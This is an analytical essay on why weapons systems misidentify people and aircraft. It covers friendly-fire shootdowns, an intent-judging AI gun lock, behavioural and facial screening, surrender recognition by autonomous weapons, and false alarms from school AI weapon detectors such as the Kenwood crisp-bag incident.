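The ship was also poorly integrated with the rest of the group. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier, and a planned ten-day exercise together lasted only two. Its crew took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen and were unclear about when the jets would return. They thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, so an unknown track heading for the ships looked like an attack.

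A legal officer was the first on the carrier group's staff to give a warning, after noticing friendly markings on a track that others were treating as a missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have stopped the second. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire.

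The investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy's summary attributed the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a crew who didn't challenge mistakes forcefully enough. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but this is hard to reconcile with the faults the same article describes, or with the more than $55 million the Navy has since spent correcting deficiencies in Aegis. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem appeared "across the board", not just on one cruiser.

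These findings are compatible if the captain had enough other information to doubt the label despite the faulty equipment. The investigators did judge his decision against all the information available to him. But he would have had much less reason to fire if the IFF display had correctly shown the jets as friendly, so human error alone does not explain the incident. The Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions, so it is hard to tell how the investigators weighed the equipment failure against the captain's decision.

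### The incidents of 2026

Three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during the US campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the official American statement, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

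Press reports blame a fighter pilot, rather than a missile battery on the ground, for the F-15E friendly fire incident. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), the incident happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. US Central Command declined to comment on the reports because of the investigation.

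Nobody has publicly established what the pilot's sensors showed. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* says it isn't clear whether the American jets had theirs switched on. A former pilot told the magazine that a missing transponder signal would not have justified firing without signs of hostile intent. He thought an F-15E was hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. His view makes a sensor fault alone a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't show whether the pilot who fired saw the jets clearly, had been told to expect them or had orders to attack.

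In September, public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that the US Congressional Research Service counted all three jets as losses to friendly fire. Experts who studied images of the incident thought that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of them. The evidence supports the conclusion that friendly forces shot down the jets, probably from a fighter, but it does not show whether the cause was IFF failure, poor coordination or pilot error.

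Even less is known about a US F-16 lost near Iran on 4 December. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reported the next day that another American fighter was believed to have shot it down. Early accounts can change, as they did in the Kuwaiti case.

Two incidents near El Paso, Texas, in February 2026 involved lasers. In one, the operators reportedly fired at a party balloon, and accounts differ on whether they hit it. In the other, the target was a US border agency's drone. A balloon has no transponder, so the lack of a signal would not have helped identify it. The drone incident suggests a lack of coordination, because someone in the government knew whose drone it was, but a sensor or an operator could also have been at fault. The cause can't be determined without a reliable account of what the operators saw and were told.

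If the target was a harmless balloon, allowing the laser shot was a false permission by the gate, whether or not the laser hit it. Allowing Gettysburg's second missile was also a false permission, although the missile missed.

### What a count of shootdowns can't show

A list of shootdowns can't give an error rate for air defences, because it counts only the errors that ended in disaster and omits the times air defences correctly recognised a friendly or civilian aircraft and held their fire.

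Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Hawley reports that US units fired in 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board adds that there were about 60 Patriot units, which could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The last row uses one million as a round number for these observations.

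| Two shootdowns divided by | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements by US units | 18% | Share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft |
| 41,000 coalition flights | 1 in 20,500 | Share of flights that Patriot shot down |
| 1,000,000 observations of friendly aircraft | 1 in 500,000 | Share of observations that ended in a shootdown |

The Army considered 18% unacceptable, and the figure fairly measures how often a decision to fire was wrong, but it depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy launched. If Patriot had engaged 90 ballistic missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have been about 2% of engagements, even though the system was no better at recognising friendly aircraft. Valduga's figure has the same problem. It says friendly forces destroyed three of the four F-15Es lost in the Iran campaign, a share that would have been lower if Iran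 had shot down more of them.

Dividing by flights avoids this problem but has others. Many of the 41,000 flights may never have come near a Patriot battery, which would make the system look safer than it was. The count also leaves out friendly aircraft that the system mislabelled but didn't shoot down. There seem to have been some, because a reporter with one Patriot unit described operators seeing missiles that didn't exist and American aircraft labelled as incoming ballistic missiles.

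An average over all flights also understates the risk to the flights in most danger. Suppose that one flight in 1,000, or 41 flights in total, had a dead transponder, and that both aircraft shot down were among them. The risk to an aircraft with a dead transponder would then have been about 5%, compared with one in 20,500 for all flights.

To measure the error rate, a military would have to record every track its air defences assessed, the label each track was given and the evidence for that label, then compare the labels with what each aircraft really was. It would also need to count the enemies its crews wrongly left alone. Recordings from the Vincennes made this comparison possible for one aircraft. If Postol is right about the battery's recorder, the Army couldn't make the comparison for the Tornado.

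## Can a machine tell a fighter from a civilian, or an attacker from a defender?

Air defence crews try to work out what an aircraft is and whose side it is on. A gate that controls shooting at people may also have to work out what those people intend. One group of researchers has proposed a gun that would judge intent and lock itself whenever firing would be morally wrong.

### A gun that judges its user

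*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes an AI system that would control whether guns can fire. In its reimagined version of the mass shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, the AI has already registered that there is a rifle in the attacker's car, and it has a list of acceptable uses for that rifle. When he tries to fire in the car park, the AI rules out self-defence and locks the weapon. If he turns to a knife instead, police officers' guns still work, because shooting him would save lives. A fingerprint lock couldn't distinguish these cases, since the attacker and the officers could all be registered users of their own guns.

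The AI would apply the doctrine of double effect, a moral principle for judging actions that have both good and bad effects. In the paper's version, an action is permissible only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount.
- The person intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means of achieving the good ones.
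- The person would rather not have to act, and the action is unavoidable.

Philosophers have long used this doctrine to justify self-defence, but under it, whether a shot is permitted depends on the shooter's state of mind. Two people could fire the same shot at the same attacker, one meaning only to stop him and the other glad of an excuse to kill him. The doctrine's conditions permit only the first person's shot, though a camera would record no difference. The last condition depends on what the shooter would have preferred, which is so hard to express in formal logic that the paper leaves it to future work.

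### What the simulations tested

Bringsjord and his co-authors described two situations in formal logic and gave them to ShadowProver, a program that searches for proofs. In the first, a gunman is about to kill an innocent person. The program proves that this is forbidden because it would end the victim's chance of pursuing any future goal, and it finds no exception under the doctrine of double effect, so the gun locks. In the second, someone shoots an attacker to save four police officers, and the program proves that the gun must not lock. The first proof took less than a second on an Apple laptop, and the second took three seconds.

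These times measure reasoning from facts that the researchers supplied. For example, the paper's definition of preventing someone from reaching a goal starts from knowledge that the person wants the goal and intends a particular action to achieve it. The program didn't have to work this out from a camera image or a voice. The paper lists the human's intentions among the things that a weapon-guarding AI must be able to know or believe, but it doesn't test any way of finding them out.

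According to a press release on Newswise, the simulations showed that the technology could "perceive a human's intent and environment" in 2.3 seconds and then stop a gun from firing. The paper doesn't support this claim, because it reports no test of perception.

The program's conclusions are only as reliable as the facts its sensors supply. If the sensors confused the attacker with the defender, the program would unlock the attacker's gun, and its proof would still be valid. Missing facts could also cause errors. In the first simulation, the gun locks because the program can't prove an exception, so a similar system might lock a defender's gun if the attacker was out of the camera's view.

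Bringsjord and colleagues answer several objections in the paper, including that the AI should enforce the law rather than ethics. They reply that their logic can handle both, but that they want the AI to behave ethically even where local laws differ greatly from standard Western ethics. A gun that enforced only the law would still have to infer intent, because whether a shooting is lawful self-defence depends partly on what the other person was about to do.

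Another objection is that criminals would use guns without the AI, like the smuggled rifles used in the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. The reply is that AI connected to sensors across a city could spot the attackers on their way and stop them. This makes recognition harder, because the system would have to find a few attackers among millions of people travelling for ordinary reasons.

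The paper suggests building the AI into hardware that nobody can alter, to stop hackers from removing it, but concedes that the problem needs a longer discussion. The AI would still make the wrong decision if the sensors gave it incorrect information.

The same paper proposes that AI could shut down a car when its driver is drunk. This is much more practical, because blood alcohol concentration is a physical quantity with a legal limit. There is no equivalent measurement for an intention to commit murder.

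### Two people with raised guns

Suppose two strangers in a car park are pointing pistols at each other. One is a robber, and the other drew a gun to stop him. Each pistol has a camera, which records a person aiming a gun at it. If the two images match in every way the software can use, any rule based on the image alone has to treat both pistols the same. Locking both is a false refusal for the defender, since the robber may still have a knife, and unlocking both is a false permission for the robber. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because both images get the same score.

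Information about what happened earlier, or about the wider situation, could separate the two people:

| Useful fact | Sensor or record that could supply it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who aimed first | A camera that was already recording | The defender may have seen the other person reach for a gun and drawn first |
| Who forced their way in | A door sensor or burglar alarm | In a home, the attacker may live there |
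| What each person said | A microphone | Both may have shouted "drop the gun" |
| Whether one had threatened the other | Messages, police files or court orders | An attacker may have no record |
| What a witness saw | An emergency call | The witness may have arrived after it began |

A pistol that switches on when its owner grips it would miss most of this. To establish who aimed first, it would need footage from before either person drew. That footage could come from a camera the owner kept running all the time, which would record a great deal of innocent behaviour, or from someone else's camera over a network, which would fail wherever there was no camera or no signal.

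Even useful context may leave too much doubt. Suppose the attacker aims first in 80% of such confrontations, and the gun's user is equally likely to be the attacker or the defender. A user who aimed second then has an 80% chance of being the defender. If the two errors are equally bad, the gun should unlock. If a false permission is ten times as bad as a false refusal, the gun should unlock only when that chance is at least 10/11, or about 91%. It would then stay locked for every defender, including those who aimed second. To unlock for a user who aimed second, it would need another independent clue that was at least two and a half times as common among defenders as among attackers.

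### Looking for intent in airport queues

Clues that strong are hard to find in people's behaviour. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) spent about $900 million between 2007 and 2012 on a programme that tried to find them. Its officers watched airport passengers, typically for less than 30 seconds each, and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers who scored above a threshold were searched while the officers questioned them informally. If their behaviour then passed a further threshold, the officers called the police. By 2012 about 3,000 officers were doing this at 176 airports.

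The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no good evidence that the method worked. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) examined four reviews that together covered more than 400 studies of how well people detect deception. Observers were right about 54% of the time, the same as or slightly better than chance. One review found that people with relevant training, such as police officers, did no better than others. Another found that people in experiments moved their hands and feet less when they lied, contrary to a common belief.

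A clue this weak barely changes the odds. If observers judge both liars and honest people correctly 54% of the time, they call 54% of liars and 46% of honest people liars. Judging someone to be a liar therefore multiplies the odds that the person is lying by only about 1.17. If one passenger in a million was planning an attack, and gave the same signs as an ordinary liar, that judgment would raise the probability that a passenger was an attacker to about 1.2 in a million.

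The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the TSA, disagreed with GAO's analysis. A study it had commissioned compared 23,265 passengers chosen for their behaviour with 71,589 chosen at random, and reported that the behavioural method found substantially more "high-risk" people. But the officers knew which passengers they had chosen at random and may have treated them differently. The airports also joined the study at different times of year, when the mix of passengers may have differed.

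The study's definition of success was also flawed. It counted passengers as high-risk if they carried false documents or serious prohibited items, or if police arrested them. None of these shows that someone intended to attack an aircraft. A 2008 study for the Department of Defense, which GAO cites, warned against counting the discovery of drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as success in identifying terrorists. A machine trained on the same records would have the same flaw, and might become very good at predicting arrests but be of little use in detecting planned attacks.

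GAO also describes a small study of a similar programme in another country. Airport officials followed up more often on passengers selected for their behaviour than on passengers selected at random. When the researchers compared the passengers selected for their behaviour with people who looked like them, the difference disappeared. The researchers concluded that the apparent success came more from profiling than from observing behaviour.

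The TSA later cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO found that 175 of the sources provided no valid evidence for any particular sign, and that the other three supported only eight of the 36 signs. The TSA ended the separate programme in the 2017 fiscal year.

These results come from unaided human observers, and machines may be able to use signs that people miss. GAO found more promising research on software that combines body movement, vocal stress and very brief facial expressions, though it was still at an early stage in 2013. GAO also reported that asking unexpected questions might help expose liars. Airport staff have time to do this, but a gun lock would have to work in the middle of an attack, when there is no time for questions.

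### What a face shows

A gun's software might look for anger in an attacker's face and fear in a defender's. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on whether particular facial movements reveal particular emotions, such as a scowl for anger, or widened eyes and a gasp for fear. They found that people make the expected face more often than chance, but not reliably enough to infer an emotion from the face alone.

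In one cited analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, people made the expected face in about 19% of emotional events on average, with a range of 15% to 25% across individual emotions. A gate that relied on the expected face to detect an emotion would therefore miss roughly four in five cases. Most of the published studies don't report how often the same face appeared without the emotion, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

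Tests with posed faces can make recognition look easier than it is. When researchers ask people to show anger or fear, their faces come much closer to the stereotype than when they feel the emotion. Barrett and colleagues also describe studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study, and 25 of 119 in another, gave the kind of smile that supposedly indicates genuine happiness. Whether a winner was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than his reported happiness did.

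Many Westerners associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand interpreted it as a threat. That interpretation would reverse which of the two people in the car park appeared to be the attacker.

Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a later study with similar findings, which used machine learning to analyse the faces of famous actors. The actors portrayed the same emotion in many different ways, and similar facial expressions didn't reliably go with the same emotion.

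Even perfect recognition of emotion would not be enough to tell an attacker from a defender, because a calm murderer can face a furious defender. At most, emotion would be one more clue to combine with who aimed first or who broke in.

### Who is a lawful target?

In war, whether someone is a lawful target depends partly on their status rather than their intent. Attackers may target enemy fighters but not civilians. Status depends on conduct as well as identity. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-profit Article 36, explains that civilians are protected from direct attack "unless and for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities. Someone can therefore be protected in the morning, a lawful target at noon and protected again later. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the law doesn't protect their target.

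Soldiers can gain protection too. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) sets out the rule against attacking people who are "hors de combat", or out of the fight. These are people who are in the enemy's power, who are defenceless because of wounds, sickness, unconsciousness or shipwreck, or who clearly express an intention to surrender. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The main treaty provision covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight, so misclassification by a poor sensor doesn't make such a person a lawful target.

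The philosopher Robert Sparrow suggests a simple way in which a machine might identify enemy troops. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, imagines a rule that looks for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Applying this rule to people in different situations shows where it would go wrong, even if both sensors worked perfectly:

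| Person | Result under the rule | Status in law |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier advancing with a rifle | Enemy soldier | Lawful target |
| Unconscious soldier lying beside a rifle | Enemy soldier | Protected |
| Soldier surrendering with raised hands and a rifle on his back | Enemy soldier | Protected |
| Farmer carrying a rifle to guard animals | Enemy soldier | Protected unless taking a direct part in hostilities |
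| Soldier operating an armed drone, with no rifle nearby | Not a soldier | Lawful target |

The rule would produce three false permissions and one false refusal in these five cases. A better gun detector wouldn't correct any of them, because whether someone has a gun is the wrong thing to check. Sparrow doesn't offer the rule as a complete solution, since he says that identifying soldiers is only half the task and a machine must also recognise nearby civilians. He says that recognising surrender is harder still.

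### Why surrender is hard to recognise

Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, and also intends the enemy to understand this. Sparrow adds that they also intend to make the message so clear that ignoring it would be unreasonable. A machine's sensors detect only movements and objects, so it has to infer these intentions.

There is no definitive list of signs of surrender. Soldiers usually lay down their weapons and raise their hands, but according to an authoritative commentary cited by Jasutis and colleagues, someone caught by surprise may raise his arms while still carrying weapons. A tank crew may turn the gun away and climb out. Pilots have no universally accepted way to surrender while in the aircraft. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because it traditionally means that one side wants to talk, not that it has given up.

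A sign may also apply to only some of the people in view, so a machine could recognise a white flag perfectly and still be wrong about who is surrendering. At Goose Green, during the Falklands War, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two of his men went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three. The incident is disputed, but one group of Argentines was apparently trying to surrender while another fought on, perhaps without seeing the flag.

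In the 2003 Iraq war, Iraqis who pretended to surrender killed US Marines in at least two ambushes. American soldiers then became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who didn't follow the expected procedure. Sparrow argues that a machine would face the same dilemma. If it always stopped attacking when people raised their hands, enemies could do so whenever it appeared and resume fighting once it left. But if it demanded more evidence of sincerity, it would kill some people who really were surrendering.

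Recognising a surrender doesn't help if the attacker's rules allow it to be ignored. According to US military logs from Iraq, an Apache helicopter crew reported that two insurgents had got out of a truck and wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them. Jasutis and colleagues endorse a critic's view that this advice was wrong. The crew already understood that the men wanted to surrender, so better sensors would not have saved them.

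### Could a machine do better than a frightened soldier?

The best-known argument for using machines starts from how badly humans perform. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls the current level of innocent civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". In the lecture abstract *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant* (2016), he argues that if autonomous weapons reduced such deaths, there could be a moral duty to use them. He compares this possible duty with Human Rights Watch's position on using precision-guided weapons in cities. He also warns that careless or hasty deployment could have terrible results.

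One reason to take the argument seriously is that fear affects how soldiers act. Jasutis and colleagues note that a tired, hungry and shocked soldier may react instinctively and not accept a surrender. A machine doesn't have to shoot first to survive. It could wait for clearer evidence, or move closer to someone who might be faking surrender, and the worst result might be the loss of some equipment. This is an advantage only if commanders are willing to lose machines, and an army that programmed them to protect themselves would give up much of it.

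According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics' core objection is that technical limitations prevent computers from exercising the human-level judgement needed to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. Sparrow takes a more modest position. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could in principle recognise surrender, but in 2015 he thought this might take decades. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, which weakens his argument about perceiving people and objects. His argument about intentions is less affected, because a clear picture of raised hands doesn't show whether the person really intends to surrender.

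Sparrow also questions the comparison with human performance. He describes three standards that a machine might have to meet:

- It recognises surrender as often as soldiers actually do in the field.
- It does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check.
- It is almost never wrong.

Arkin's argument relies on the first standard. If machines make fewer fatal mistakes than real soldiers, using them in the same role saves lives. Sparrow replies that we already expect soldiers to do better than their average, which includes negligence and cases where nobody tried to check. He adds that people who surrender are owed the same care whether they face a human or a machine. He also considers the argument that machines should be nearly perfect, since surrendered soldiers have a right not to be attacked and machines don't share the limits of human senses, but he leaves the choice of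 standard open.

The standards can give different results because an average error rate doesn't show who is at risk. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers try to surrender and that 30 of them have injured arms they can't raise. Human troops wrongly attack 50 of the 1,000, or 5%. A machine spares everyone who raises their hands but attacks all 30 injured soldiers. It makes 20 fewer fatal errors and so meets the first standard, yet the injured soldiers have no chance of surrendering to it. A fair test would therefore have to report results for each kind of surrender as well as an overall rate.

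A fair comparison would also judge the humans and the machine on the same situations and count both kinds of error. If the machine's tests left out fake surrenders and the soldiers' record included them, the machine would look better than it was.

Limiting autonomous weapons to narrow missions makes recognition easier in some cases but not others. Arkin argues for using them only in limited circumstances, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers, guarding a demilitarised zone and fighting high-intensity wars between states. A demilitarised zone, for example, may contain few civilians. Room clearing seems a much worse choice because it puts the machine close to people who may be hiding, wounded or trying to surrender, often in the urban settings where Sparrow expects recognition to be hardest.

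### Giving the machine less to recognise

Designers can avoid some of these problems by restricting what a weapon attacks. Sparrow thinks the best option is to keep autonomous weapons in settings where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes on deck, for example, and there are few civilian objects a machine might mistake for a submarine. This restriction would keep the weapons out of much of the fighting on land. Attacking only people who are firing would also avoid most mistakes about surrender, but enemies could protect themselves by holding their fire whenever the weapon was near.

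Another idea is to give troops a radio beacon that signals surrender in a form machines can detect. But machines would still have to recognise raised hands and white flags unless armies agreed that anyone without an active beacon was still a target. That rule would repeat the error of treating an aircraft's missing IFF reply as proof that it is hostile. A soldier might have lost the beacon or never had one, and Sparrow considers it wildly implausible that irregular militias could equip all their members.

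Jasutis and colleagues describe a Ukrainian project that uses drones to arrange surrenders but leaves the decision to a human. A Russian soldier contacts a hotline and receives a time and place. When the drone arrives, he raises his hands, and its operator moves it up and down to acknowledge the signal. The drone then leads the soldier to Ukrainian troops. Arranging the surrender in advance makes his raised hands much easier to interpret, but this method doesn't help a soldier who decides to give up in the middle of an attack.

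Requiring a human to approve each attack would also remove the need for the machine to recognise surrender. Sparrow objects that this fails when communications are down or events move too fast for a person to judge, which is when autonomous weapons are most useful.

How much a weapon has to recognise also depends on how long it operates after launch. Sparrow describes a weapon as on a "tight leash" if it strikes soon after a person has checked the possible targets, and on a "long leash" if it may search for hours and choose targets that nobody has seen. Suppose a weapon fails to recognise half of all surrenders. If one target in 1,000 surrenders between launch and impact when the weapon is on a tight leash, it would strike a surrendered target in one attack out of 2,000. If one in 20 surrenders when the weapon is on a long leash, it would do so in one attack out of 40.

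Some would let a weapon operate with little human supervision if the predicted rate at which it hits people who have surrendered were low enough. Sparrow thinks a low rate may not satisfy the duty to take precautions, if that duty is owed to each person whose life is at risk. A commander who launches such a weapon may have a good estimate of that rate, but nobody has checked whether the person it is about to attack has surrendered.

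## Why are most alarms from weapon detectors false?

Most alarms from weapon detectors are false mainly because the base rate is low: almost nobody who walks past a school's cameras or through its doors is armed. This is true even though guns have a fairly consistent shape, which makes detecting them easier than judging intent. How much a false alarm matters depends on the response, which may be a teacher looking in a bag or police pointing guns at a teenager.

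### Cameras and walk-through scanners

Schools mainly use two kinds of weapon detector. Omnilert and ZeroEyes sell software that searches footage from existing security cameras for a visible gun. Evolv makes scanners that people walk through at an entrance without emptying their pockets. The scanners' software is meant to tell hidden weapons from everyday metal objects such as keys.

| | Camera software | Walk-through scanner |
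|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Objects in view of a connected camera | Objects that people carry through the entrance |
| Harmless things that have set it off | A bag of crisps, a clarinet | Laptops, umbrellas, glasses cases |
| What it can't detect | A gun in a bag or out of view | A gun that comes in another way |
| When it can help | Once someone shows a gun | Before a weapon gets inside |

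Omnilert's software estimates how likely an object is to be a threat. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the company's monitoring staff review the alert before school security staff see it (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The school then decides whether to involve the police.

### Bag checks in Baltimore

Baltimore City's school system has 53 Evolv scanners at 27 high schools. According to WCBM's *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school*, officials told a city council hearing in January 2026 that the scanners processed about 14,000 entries each morning and raised an alert for about 30% of them, or about 4,200. Most alerts were for things like laptops, glasses cases and water bottles. The scanners found no guns in the previous school year, and had found only a BB gun in the current year by the time of the hearing.

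At those rates, a 180-day school year would have about 2.5 million entries and 756,000 alerts, with no guns. WCBM attributes the daily figures to a pilot, so these totals are rough.

Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools* reports that scanners in an earlier trial at six of the city's schools made about 73,000 scans, raised 17,500 alerts and found 10 weapons, or one weapon for every 1,750 alerts. The article gives the share of real alerts as 1%, but 10 out of 17,500 is about 0.06%. For half of the alerts to be real, the scanners would have had to find the same 10 weapons with only 10 false alarms instead of about 17,490.

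Alert rates vary between districts. The superintendent in Upper Darby, Pennsylvania, told CBS News that the scanners had raised 70,000 alerts for almost 800,000 visitors, or about 9%. Upper Darby may have used a less sensitive setting, or people there may have carried fewer laptops. Nobody knows how many weapons the scanners missed in either district, so the lower rate doesn't show that Upper Darby's scanners were better.

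Bag checks take staff time. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that Jefferson County, Kentucky, planned to put three people at each checkpoint: one to pass laptops around the scanner, one to watch for alerts and one to search people. If each of Baltimore's 4,200 checks took 15 seconds, staff would spend a total of 17.5 hours on them every morning, or about 39 minutes per school.

This many false alarms may be acceptable. At one weapon per 1,750 alerts, checking every bag is worthwhile if missing a weapon is more than about 1,750 times as bad as an unnecessary search, which is easy to believe of a loaded gun but less so of a penknife. The calculation assumes that the search finds the weapon, but someone who has opened hundreds of bags and found only laptops may not look carefully at the next one. Staff also have to inspect anything they allow to bypass the scanner, or people could easily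 bring in weapons that way.

### What the 99% figure counts

Omnilert's alerts are much rarer than Evolv's, but they can bring armed police. The most widely quoted figure about them comes from Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated the Kenwood High School incident of October 2025. It reported that more than 99% of alerts in Baltimore County, a separate district from the city, were false.

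According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general found that the system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required staff to alert the police. This figure measures how often alerts needed a police response. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* partly reflects this by describing the rest as "false positives that did not require a police response", while The New Republic simply calls them false positives.

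The difference matters because the software can correctly recognise the shape of a gun when no police response is needed, for example when it flags a toy gun or an officer's own pistol. The share of alerts with nothing resembling a gun in the picture could therefore be lower than 99%.

The software may rarely make a mistake on any one camera, even if almost every alert is false. Lon Engel, a lawyer for students suing over the Kenwood incident, claims in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* that the county has 12 false positives a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so each would produce a false alert about once every two years. If every camera checked one image per second, the software would make 12 errors in about 820 million images a day. Real guns are so rare that false alerts still outnumber them.

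The software's confidence ratings can make false alarms look likely to be real. According to the students' complaint, as described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the Kenwood alert had a confidence rating of 90%. If ratings like this were real probabilities, about nine in ten alerts with that rating would show a gun. That is hard to reconcile with fewer than 1% of all alerts needing the police, unless nearly all the others had very low ratings. A likely explanation is that nobody corrected the rating for how rare guns are in schools.

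### Kenwood, minute by minute

The times below come mostly from the district, and much of the detail comes from the students' complaint, which no court has yet tested.

| Time on 20 October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:30 p.m. | Taki Allen, aged 16, and three friends wait for a ride home after football practice |
| Shortly before 7:04 | The software flags Allen, and Omnilert's monitoring staff approve the alert |
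| 7:04 | The alert goes to five people in the school system and ten in the police department |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it, and the system notifies the original recipients |
| 7:17 | The principal sends a screenshot to the school's police officer, who contacts the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

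At least six police cars came. Officers made the four students kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. According to PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school*, the officers took another three minutes to spot the crisp bag in a bin and work out what had happened.

Two groups had reviewed the alert by then, and they disagreed. In *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, Omnilert told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun and that its staff had "verified and forwarded" it within seconds. The district's reviewers took up to two minutes and, according to the complaint, recognised a bag of crisps.

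It isn't clear why the software gave a false alert. The Banner reports that Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded instead that the software responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. If that is right, a phone held the same way might also cause an alert.

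According to the inspector general, the principal made the call because she missed the cancellation. She opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text saying that the reviewers had cancelled the alert. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds. Engel says that she overrode the cancellation, and he questions whether she had the authority. If she missed it, the school needs a display that makes cancellations obvious, whereas an override would call for a clear rule about who has the final say.

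The principal may not have been sure there was a weapon. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, says she acknowledged in her message that the object might not be a weapon. But Baltimore County Public Schools says the first officer was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. If both accounts are right, the report he received left out her doubt.

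WMAR-2 News reports that the inspector general warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. She recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and train senior staff and police twice a year. The Banner also reports a recommendation that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Training may have been a weakness. Investigators were told that administrators had been trained in person, but the district provided no attendance records to confirm this.

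The inspector general also found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and doesn't use race or gender. This doesn't show that its errors affect everyone equally, because a classifier that doesn't use race can still be less accurate on images of people with darker skin. To check, the district would have to compare how often the software wrongly flags students of different races in similar conditions. Allen's grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have called the police if the students had been white, which couldn't be determined by testing the software.

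### The lawsuit and the replies

Allen and the three friends sued on 17 November 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* lists the defendants as Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education and individual school and police officials. The students allege that the police unlawfully stopped and searched them, that school officials lacked adequate procedures and that Omnilert was negligent.

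They want damages and a court order to stop the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until adequate procedures exist for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The order would not require the software to make fewer mistakes.

The district and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit. Myriam Rogers, the superintendent at the time of the incident, had earlier said the program worked as intended by sending an alert for humans to check. Omnilert apologised to the students and said "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It defended sending anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome".

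The company's earlier marketing had a different emphasis. The New Republic quotes a claim that the software distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects to "diminish false positives". Even if it does, most of its alerts could still be false, which a school that read the claim might not expect.

### When the reviewers get it wrong

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown because ZeroEyes' system mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. The district's reviewers at Kenwood had recognized the false alarm there, but at Oviedo the review by ZeroEyes' own analysts apparently failed, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*.

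The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school, which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like a gun. That would make the mistake more understandable, but the analysts were there to check what the object was, however the student held it.

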